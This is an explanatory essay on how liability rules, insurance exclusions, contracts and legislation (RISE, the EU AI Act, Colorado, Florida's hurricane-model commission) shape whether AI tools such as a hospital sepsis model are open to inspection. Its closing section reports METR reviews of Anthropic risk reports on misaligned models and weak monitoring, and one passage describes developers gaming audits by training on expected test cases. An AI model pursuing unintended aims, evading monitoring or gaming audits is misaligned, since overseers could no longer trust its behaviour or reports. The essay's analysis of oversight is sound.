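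Many software agreements set the cap at the fees paid over the previous 12 months, according to the law firm Foley & Lardner's *AI Contracts in Health Care*. Suppose the invented hospital group pays $300,000 a year for its model and has to pay patients $5 million. Under that cap, it can recover at most $300,000 from the developer. If the developer prevented four of the ten errors, the group would have to pay patients only $3 million, but the developer would still owe the group $300,000. Preventing those errors might help the developer keep a customer, but it wouldn't reduce its liability.

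An indemnity, a promise to reimburse specified losses, could give the developer a better reason to invest. If the developer had to cover all the losses from errors in the model's output, preventing four of them would save it $2 million. Mello and Guha suggest that developers should pay for these errors, while hospitals should pay for those caused by misuse or poor deployment. This division would also give the hospital a reason to use the model carefully. In 2024, Mello and Guha thought hospitals could bargain for such terms because many developers were competing for their business.

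Developers typically try to exclude a model's outputs from the indemnity they give a hospital, particularly if the hospital has customised the model, and may cover only intended uses, according to the law firm ArentFox Schiff's *AI Service Agreements in Health Care*. An indemnity with those exclusions might cover a copyright claim but not a missed case of sepsis. De Chiara and colleagues cite Microsoft's 2023 promise to protect paying customers from copyright claims over its AI's output, and suggest that such a promise can commit a developer to preventing infringement, since the developer will pay for any failure.

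Contract terms can also affect patients who never agreed to them. In *Sampson v. HeartWise Health Systems* (2023), a heart-screening program found nothing wrong with a young adult whose relatives had been born with heart defects. The physicians accepted the result, and the patient died weeks later. Mello and Guha report that the court dismissed the ordinary negligence claim against the developer, partly because its licence made physicians responsible for the final decision. The claim against the physicians could go to trial.

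Professionals who use ordinary chatbots may have even less protection. *Shadow AI in Consumer Health* reports that under OpenAI's terms, people use ChatGPT's outputs at their sole risk and should not treat them as a substitute for professional advice. A doctor who consults a consumer chatbot would therefore struggle to argue that its developer offered her an expert opinion.

### Insurers' AI exclusions

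Insurance also affects a deployer's incentives. If the hospital group pays the same premium whether or not it inspects the model, it has less reason to inspect. If its insurer charges $5.5 million to cover a closed model and $3.3 million to cover an inspectable one, the group saves $2.2 million on premiums by spending $1 million on inspection.

During 2026, however, many American insurers moved towards excluding AI risks. Lyons (2026), in *Arising Out of AI?*, explains that older policies often covered AI by default because they did not mention it, which is known as "silent AI". In January, the organisation that drafts standard policy forms introduced CG 40 47, an optional exclusion for general liability policies that removes cover for injury and damage "arising out of" generative AI. Lyons points out that insurers have little history to price from and that one fault can cause many identical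 claims. For example, a miscalibrated AI on a production line could approve thousands of defective products before anyone noticed.

Rosanes (2026), in *ISO's generative AI exclusion is already on thousands of CGL policies*, reports that by April, Chubb, Travelers, AIG and two other large insurers had filed to use the ISO exclusion or their own equivalents. A review of state filings found 2,369 records of generative AI exclusions in force across 49 states by mid-2026. These records do not show how many customers have lost cover. In July, Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026) cautioned that it might take some time to learn how widely insurers were using the exclusions.

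General liability policies usually leave malpractice to separate professional policies, so AI exclusions in professional policies matter more to doctors, lawyers and engineers. Lucas (2026) reports in *Why your clients probably aren’t covered for AI* that these exclusions are spreading to errors-and-omissions policies, which cover mistakes in professional work. The law firm Lathrop GPM's *The AI Coverage Gap* describes "absolute" exclusions in some management and professional policies, including those for company directors. A director with a good defence under Delaware's section 141(e) might therefore have no insurance for the cost of proving it.

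The wording is likely to cause disputes. The standard form defines generative AI as a trained system able to create "content or responses", according to *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*, from the insurance agents' association Big "I". A chatbot clearly qualifies, but lawyers could argue about whether a sepsis score is a "response". Saini (2026) reports in *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says* that John Doyle, head of the insurance broker Marsh, warned of "real confusion and uncertainty" and called for a more nuanced approach.

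An exclusion may encourage a large hospital group to inspect its models, because it leaves the group to pay for its own errors. But a small medical company with $200,000 in assets cannot pay more than that, so it has little financial reason to prevent a $500,000 error, and its patient may go largely uncompensated. An exclusion for anything arising out of generative AI also applies no matter how well the deployer has tested its model.

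Insurers could do more to encourage inspectability by making cover depend on specified tests. The law firm Fenwick's *The End of ‘Silent AI’?* reports that insurers cited the opacity of AI systems as one reason for reducing cover, which suggests that inspectable systems should be easier to insure. Some insurers have begun to offer policies that expressly cover AI, but few customers have them.

### The costs of opening a model

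Making a system inspectable can reduce its accuracy if it requires a simpler model. Negligence law already gives doctors a reason to consider this trade-off, since they may have to defend their choice of model. An explained model is easier to defend than an equally accurate unexplained one. If the unexplained model is more accurate, the better choice depends on how many errors the explanations help doctors catch.

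Suppose the unexplained model finds 95 of 100 tumours and doctors notice one of the five it misses, for a total of 96. The explained model finds 93. It is better overall if its explanations help doctors notice four of the seven it misses, for a total of 97, but worse if they notice only one, for a total of 94. A hospital should therefore test each model together with the doctors who will use it. It may also avoid the trade-off by testing a complex model more thoroughly instead of replacing it.

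Developers have a legitimate interest in keeping trade secrets, since a competitor could otherwise copy a model without paying to develop it. But a hospital rarely needs everything the developer wants to protect. *Institutional Approval Is Not Public Authorization* recommends contracts that provide for version histories, logs, test results for different groups of patients, and audits by qualified independent reviewers. Developers can provide these without unrestricted disclosure of the source code, and the hospital can agree to keep them confidential. The logs are particularly important because, as the lawyer Alaap Shah says in Epstein Becker Green's *Alaap B. Shah Featured in PYMNTS on Building Defensible AI Governance*, developers often hold the records a hospital would need to explain a failure.

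People may also use what they learn about a model to manipulate it. If criminals discover that a bank's fraud model flags transfers above $9,000, they can send $8,900. This is a good reason not to publish the threshold, but the bank can still show it to an auditor. The argument for secrecy is weaker for a sepsis model because a patient cannot easily change her blood count to get a better score. Developers can also game inspection by training a model on the cases they expect an auditor to use, so auditors need to keep some test cases secret.

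The cost of inspection is a more serious problem for small deployers. A doctor who uses the invented model in 100 decisions a year would expect one undetected error every ten years, or an average loss of $50,000 a year. She could not justify spending $1 million a year on inspection even if she had to pay for every error. But if 50 hospital groups shared the $1 million annual cost of testing the same model, each would pay $20,000 a year. A group would benefit if the testing prevented more than one $500,000 error every 25 years. Each group would still need to run some tests on its own patients.

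## Which laws make legal protection depend on openness?

A clinic that cannot afford to test a model depends on what the developer will reveal. Legislators can offer immunity to developers that publish information about their models, as a bill in the US Congress proposes. They can require developers to inform deployers and give evidence to courts, as the European Union does. They can also appoint experts to examine models in confidence, as Florida does for hurricane models.

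| Rules | What the developer opens | Who sees it | Who pays for the remaining errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| RISE bill in the US Congress (not law) | Model card, instructions to the model, known failures | Everyone | Usually the professional, her employer or the injured person |
| EU law | Instructions for use, and evidence after an injury | Deployers, then courts and the injured person | The developer, if a defect caused the injury |
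| Florida's hurricane rules | The model itself, including its code | Experts working for the state | Insurers if premiums are too low, homeowners if they are too high |

Suppose a hospital requires a nurse to act on every alert from a closed sepsis model, and the model mistakes leukaemia patients' abnormal blood counts for signs of infection. After a false alert, she gives one of these patients fluids he does not need, which collect in his lungs and cause lasting harm. Her legal position and his chance of compensation would differ under each set of rules.

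### What the RISE bill offers developers

Senator Cynthia Lummis, a Wyoming Republican, introduced the *Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise Act of 2025*, known as RISE, in the U.S. Congress in June 2025. Under section 4, a developer would be immune from civil liability for errors its product makes while a "learned professional" is using it to serve a client. In return, the developer would have to:

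- publish a model card before deployment, including a description of the safeguards against errors
- publish the model specification, meaning the instructions that shape the product's behaviour, including hidden system prompts and the guidance for people who rate its answers during training
- give professionals clear documentation of the product's known limitations and failure modes, and of the uses it suits.

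The specification would be most useful for chatbots. Suppose a drug-information chatbot has a hidden instruction to keep its answers under 100 words, so it leaves out rare interactions. A pharmacist who had read the instruction would know to ask about interactions separately. A sepsis model that turns a patient's measurements into a score may have no such instructions, so its specification could be almost empty.

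Developers would not have to publish code or weights, and no agency would check their model cards. A card would have to meet industry standards and be at least as rigorous as those of the developer's peers. If all developers in a field publish cards with little detail, a similar card may be enough.

The developer may redact parts of the specification only to protect trade secrets unrelated to safety, and it must justify each redaction in writing. The bill allows no redactions in the model card. No agency would review the justifications, so a judge might be the first outsider to question one, after an injury.

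The immunity covers ordinary negligence but not recklessness or wilful misconduct. A developer that forgot to test its model on leukaemia patients would be immune, whereas one that knew the model endangered them and sold it without a warning probably would not be. The bill would also preserve state-law claims for fraud, knowing misrepresentation or use outside professional practice, but would override the rest of state liability law. PYMNTS contrasts the bill with a moratorium that Congress was considering at the time, which would also have stopped states from regulating AI's design.

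Developers would have 30 days to update their documents after releasing a new version or discovering a new and material failure mode. Suppose a developer discovers the leukaemia problem on 1 March. It has until 31 March to update its documents, and if a false alert injures a patient on 20 March, it is still immune unless it was reckless. If it publishes nothing and a second patient is injured on 10 April, it loses its immunity only if the missing update caused the injury. VentureBeat (2025) therefore overstated the penalty when it reported that a developer would lose its protection by missing the deadline.

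### Professionals who did not choose the tool

Lummis's bill contains no defence for professionals and does not mention compulsory tools. In *Lummis Introduces AI Legislation to Foster Development & Strengthen Professional Responsibility* (2025), the senator's office said that professionals would still have a duty to verify a system's outputs and stand behind their advice. Lummis argued that disclosure would let them make informed decisions about the AI tools "they choose to utilize". A nurse who must use her hospital's model did not choose it, and she may not be free to act on what she reads about it.

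A model card could even make the nurse's position worse. If it mentions false alarms in leukaemia patients, the patient's lawyer can call that a red flag and ask why she followed the alert. If the developer never tested the model on such patients, it has no known failure to disclose, so it keeps its immunity and the nurse gets no warning.

The rule on late updates also works badly when a tool is compulsory. To defeat the developer's immunity, the second patient must show that a timely warning would have prevented his injury. The developer can reply that the nurse had to follow the alert even if she had read the warning. The patient's best answer is that the hospital would have read the warning and changed its protocol, but he would need evidence that the hospital paid attention to such warnings.

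The patient might have a better argument from the definitions. A learned professional must be someone who "exercises independent professional judgment when using tools". A nurse following a compulsory protocol arguably does not, in which case the immunity would not apply and the patient could sue the developer. But if the hospital lets nurses seek a physician's approval to deviate, as Melissa Beebe's did, the developer could reply that they still exercise judgment. If Congress wants to exclude compulsory tools from the immunity, it would be much safer to say so directly.

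The bill also defines "developer" broadly enough to include a company that modifies a product. A hospital that retrained a vendor's model on its own patients' data could therefore claim to be a developer, publish the documents and seek immunity, which might leave the patient with only the nurse to sue.

### Arguments over RISE

Lummis's office argues that differing state liability rules discourage developers from building AI for professionals, even when those professionals use it responsibly. Supporters also see the immunity as a way to get developers to disclose information they would otherwise keep secret. Daniel Kokotajlo, policy lead at the nonprofit AI Futures Project, said his team had advised Lummis's office on the draft and tentatively endorsed the result.

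VentureBeat reports that Kokotajlo was concerned that a company could keep its specification secret by accepting liability, that 30 days could be too long in a crisis, and that companies might redact too much in the name of intellectual property. To limit redactions, he suggested requiring companies to explain how each one serves the public interest.

The first reservation is the most serious for closed professional tools. A patient injured by a secretive developer's model would keep the claims he has today, but those claims are often weak, because a developer that warned the clinician can already invoke the learned intermediary doctrine and patients struggle to prove that software was defective. Immunity therefore gives a developer little reason to publish if it expects to pay almost nothing in damages. Developers that expect large claims have a strong reason to publish, but patients would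 then lose those claims.

Another drawback of disclosure, as VentureBeat mentions, is that published prompts and failure modes help attackers as well as professionals. This matters more for a chatbot that anyone can query than for a sepsis model inside a hospital's record system. The developer could describe what an instruction does without printing its exact words, but the bill would not count that as publishing the specification.

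Other bills would divide responsibility differently. Steptoe's *Federal Artificial Intelligence Legislative Tracker* (2026) describes the AI LEAD Act, which would let people sue both developers and deployers for harm caused by their AI systems. It also lists Senator Edward Markey's Right to Override Act, which would protect health professionals who override an AI tool's output. Markey's bill would help a nurse who refuses to give the fluids, but not one who gives them because she trusts the alert.

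None of these bills has become law. RISE would have taken effect on 1 December 2025, but in August 2026 Steptoe still listed it as introduced. It will lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027. Lummis is leaving the Senate then, so another senator would have to reintroduce it.

### European duties to inform and oversee

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 imposes duties on developers and deployers of high-risk systems instead of offering them immunity. Article 13 requires developers, which the Act calls providers, to give deployers instructions for use. The instructions must state the system's purpose, its accuracy, the known or foreseeable circumstances in which using it could create risks and, "when appropriate", how well it performs for the specific groups of people on whom deployers will use it. They must also help deployers interpret the system's output.

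For a sepsis model, that could produce the figure the nurse needs. The instructions might state, for example, that 45 per cent of alerts are false overall, but 80 per cent are false for leukaemia patients. If the model uses white blood cell counts, a developer would struggle to argue that it was not appropriate to report leukaemia separately, since the disease is an obvious cause of abnormal counts.

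Article 14 requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The people in charge of oversight must be able to understand a system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the output correctly, and disregard or override it. Article 26 then requires deployers to:

- follow the instructions for use
- give the job of oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support
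- monitor the system, and suspend it if they have reason to think that using it as instructed creates a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights
- keep the logs under their control for at least six months.

These articles do not give every user a right to override. The hospital could make a physician the overseer and still require the nurse to follow alerts until he answers. If she has to wait 40 minutes for him, the hospital has given the authority to override to someone who cannot use it in time. Regulators could fine the hospital for breaching these duties, generally up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The Act gives the nurse no defence to negligence and the patient no right to claim compensation.

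The nurse will also have to wait for the Act's high-risk duties to apply. An amendment in force since July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses the Act lists, such as credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The later date would normally apply to a sepsis model. In December 2025 the European Commission also proposed moving medical devices out of the Act's direct requirements and regulating their AI through device law, which could change her hospital's duties again.

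### When a developer withholds evidence

Europe's new Product Liability Directive helps injured patients more than the AI Act does. The directive treats software, including AI, as a product, and makes the developer pay for injuries caused by a defect even if the developer was careful. A licence that puts all responsibility on the hospital cannot remove the patient's claim. The directive applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026.

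He still has to prove his injury, the defect and the link between them. Under Article 9, if he presents enough facts and evidence to make his claim plausible, the court can order the developer to disclose relevant evidence. The order must be necessary and proportionate, and the court can protect trade secrets, for instance by limiting who may read the documents.

Suppose the hospital's records show that 24 of the last 30 sepsis alerts for leukaemia patients were false. The patient presents those records and asks for the developer's test results for people with blood cancers. If the court orders disclosure and the developer refuses, Article 10 requires the court to presume that the model was defective. The developer may rebut the presumption, but it would struggle to do so without disclosing those results.

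A developer that never ran the test has no results to withhold. The directive deals with this partly by imposing liability without fault, so the developer cannot defend itself by showing that it did not know about the problem. It can escape liability if no one could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time, though countries may limit that defence. It is unlikely to work here, because the developer could have found the problem by counting false alarms in one group of patients. If technical complexity makes it excessively difficult for the patient to prove a defect even after disclosure, the court must presume one once he shows that it is likely.

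A mistake does not by itself make a model defective. Defectiveness depends on how much safety people are entitled to expect, and even a good sepsis model raises many false alarms. If the patient's alert was one of those, the developer may owe him nothing. He would then have to sue the hospital or the nurse for negligence under national law.

The directive helps the nurse mainly by giving the patient someone else to sue. Only a person claiming compensation for a defective product has the right to demand the developer's evidence, so a nurse defending a negligence claim would have to seek the documents under ordinary court procedure. Professionals in finance gain less, because the directive covers death, personal injury, property damage and data loss but not purely financial losses, so a borrower rejected by a faulty model cannot claim under it.

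### Colorado's narrower law

Colorado came close to making legal protection depend directly on openness. Its 2024 AI Act would have given developers and deployers that complied with their duties a rebuttable presumption that they had used reasonable care to prevent discrimination. According to the law firm Lowenstein Sandler, developers would have had to give deployers summaries of training data and descriptions of known discrimination risks, and report such risks to the state attorney general within 90 days of discovering them. Deployers would have had to assess their systems' impact.

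That law never took effect. Morrison Foerster (2026) reports that Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement on 14 May 2026, before the original was due to start on 30 June. Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) attributes the change to worries about overregulation, reflected in the Trump administration's campaign against state AI laws and Europe's decision to delay its own Act. The new law drops the impact assessments and focuses on "automated decision-making technology".

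According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026), Colorado's new law covers tools that "materially influence" consequential decisions about consumers. It will take effect on 1 January 2027 unless a lawsuit by the AI company x.AI delays it. Developers must keep compliance records for three years.

Consumers will be entitled to some disclosures about these decisions. If one goes against them, they can correct inaccurate personal information and in some cases have a person reconsider the decision. But the privacy group EPIC points out that the law exempts many of the industries likely to use such tools, that only the attorney general can enforce it, and that individuals cannot sue.

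These rights suit someone whose application a company has refused. A later human review cannot help a patient who has already received the wrong fluids, and he could not sue under the new law. The law also would not give the nurse a defence or the evidence to support one. The 2024 Act would not have helped either of them much more, because it dealt with discrimination rather than medical errors in general.

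### Florida's inspectors of hurricane models

In 1995, three years after Hurricane Andrew bankrupted several insurers, Florida created the Commission on Hurricane Loss Projection Methodology. Insurers set premiums using models that simulate thousands of possible storms and estimate the damage to each building. The companies that sold these models would not publish them, and few insurers or officials could have judged all the meteorology, engineering and statistics in them anyway.

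The commission's 12 members include specialists in those fields and the state's insurance consumer advocate. A developer seeking approval submits a public document explaining how its model meets the commission's standards. The commission then sends a team to the developer's offices, normally with a meteorologist, a structural engineer, a statistician, an actuary and a computer scientist. The team can examine code, data and other trade secrets left out of the public document. Commissioners can discuss those secrets in a closed meeting before they vote. To be approved, a model must meet every standard.

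One standard requires predicted losses to have a logical relationship to risk, so a model may not, for example, predict higher losses for a better-built house, all else being equal. The actuary who found that a hail model charged less for a 25-year-old roof than for a 15-year-old one could not find out why, because the vendor refused to explain. A team with this kind of access could look for the cause in the code and the claims data, and reject the model if it found no good reason for the lower charge.

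Inspection is especially important for hurricane models because their estimates take so long to check against outcomes. If a model puts the chance of a certain loss at 1 per cent a year, nobody can test that estimate within a normal career. But hospitals learn within days whether most patients had sepsis, so inspectors of a sepsis model could spend less time on the code and more on the records of different groups of patients.

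Insurers must use models that the commission has accepted when they estimate hurricane losses for a proposed premium, and they may not adjust the results to suit themselves. An insurer therefore does not have to prove the model's reliability each time it files for new premiums, though regulators can still challenge other parts of the filing. Acceptance does not guarantee accuracy, and accepted models can give quite different estimates for the same area. The commission does not refund homeowners who have paid too much.

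Florida has also paid for its own hurricane model, developed by a team led from Florida International University. Regulators can compare a private model's figures with this independent estimate, which makes shared errors easier to notice. A health department might get the same benefit more cheaply by testing every vendor's sepsis model on a set of patient records it keeps secret.

Suppose a state had a similar commission for hospital models. Its inspectors could ask for the leukaemia results, discover the false alarms and accept the model only for other patients, so the nurse would never have received the alert. If the inspectors missed the problem, she could at least argue that she had relied on a model that qualified experts had examined, and she would not need to understand it herself.

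Florida's arrangement would be difficult to copy in hospitals for two reasons. First, an insurer can tolerate errors that cancel out, since a model that is $100 too high for one house and $100 too low for the next still predicts the right total. But a patient who receives unnecessary fluids gains nothing from another patient's correct treatment. Second, the commission approves a particular version of a model and revises its standards about every two years, while an AI developer may release several versions in that time. Hospital inspectors would need to decide quickly which updates were minor and which required a new review.

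### Private verifiers

A government that lacks its own experts could license private organisations to inspect models. The FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan proposed in July 2026 with other members of both parties, would do this for the most advanced AI. *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) describes it as a stand-alone bill drawn from the broader Great American AI Act. The FRONTIER Act would require the largest developers to hire a licensed verifier to report at least every six months on how they manage catastrophic risks. If the verifier found that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to refer the model to the Secretary of Commerce, who could restrict or suspend its use.

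Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) quotes Representative Scott Franklin, another sponsor, saying that not every AI developer should face the same regulation. That is reasonable for catastrophic risks, but it means the verifiers would probably never examine a small company's sepsis model. The bill was still at the introductory stage in August 2026. Nothing in Steptoe's summary suggests that a good report would protect a developer from claims by injured patients.

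In its original form, SB 813, a California bill of 2025, would have given a developer a defence to some injury claims if a state-approved private body had certified its model. The bill stalled. Its supporters could argue that certification gives a court more information than a model card, because somebody other than the developer has checked the evidence. But patients would bear the losses from any flaw the certifier missed, unless the law made the certifier or the developer compensate them.

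It also matters who chooses the verifier. Florida's inspectors work for the commission, and a developer cannot replace them with a more lenient team. Under the FRONTIER Act, developers would hire their own verifiers, much as sellers of mortgage securities hired the agencies that rated them before 2008. A verifier earning $2 million a year from one developer would have a reason not to fail that developer's model. Regulators' power to revoke licences would help, but they would first have to notice that a verifier was too lenient. They could remove much of the conflict of interest by assigning verifiers themselves and charging developers a standard fee.

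### When an inspector sees more than the public

Recent reviews of the AI company Anthropic illustrate what outsiders can miss. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI, examined the company's August 2026 risk report, which has a public version and a fuller internal one. One section covered misalignment, the danger that a model will pursue aims its developers did not intend.

In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed for METR that the risk of catastrophe had been low in July. But they had read examples, left out of the public version of the report, that made Anthropic's monitoring of its models look weaker than the public evidence did. Their review was relatively lightweight because they worked only from the internal report. Anthropic could have redacted the review or vetoed its publication, but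 it removed nothing.

The next reviews dealt with how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) says the public report put the speedup at less than a factor of two, while the private version gave a central estimate just below two and acknowledged that the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again agreed that catastrophic risks had been low, but said the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

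METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic used its right to redact this time. To avoid helping competitors, the company removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR had kept the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether the findings depended on them, so readers know how much they have to take on trust, although they cannot check the evidence.

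Inspectors can also get a developer to correct what it publishes. In a review published in May, METR (2026) found that an earlier Anthropic report did not adequately support its conclusion about the risks of automated research. METR expected Anthropic to revise the public version. A nurse's hospital could benefit in the same way if an inspector made a vendor correct an overoptimistic model card.

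METR's reviews concern catastrophic risks and gave Anthropic no immunity, but a hospital that hires an inspector could use similar terms. The inspector might agree not to reveal the vendor's data but keep the right to warn the hospital that the published accuracy figures are too favourable for people with blood cancers. The hospital could then switch off the alerts for those patients without learning how the model works. If the hospital received the warning and did not change its protocol, the nurse would have a good argument that the hospital should compensate the patient.
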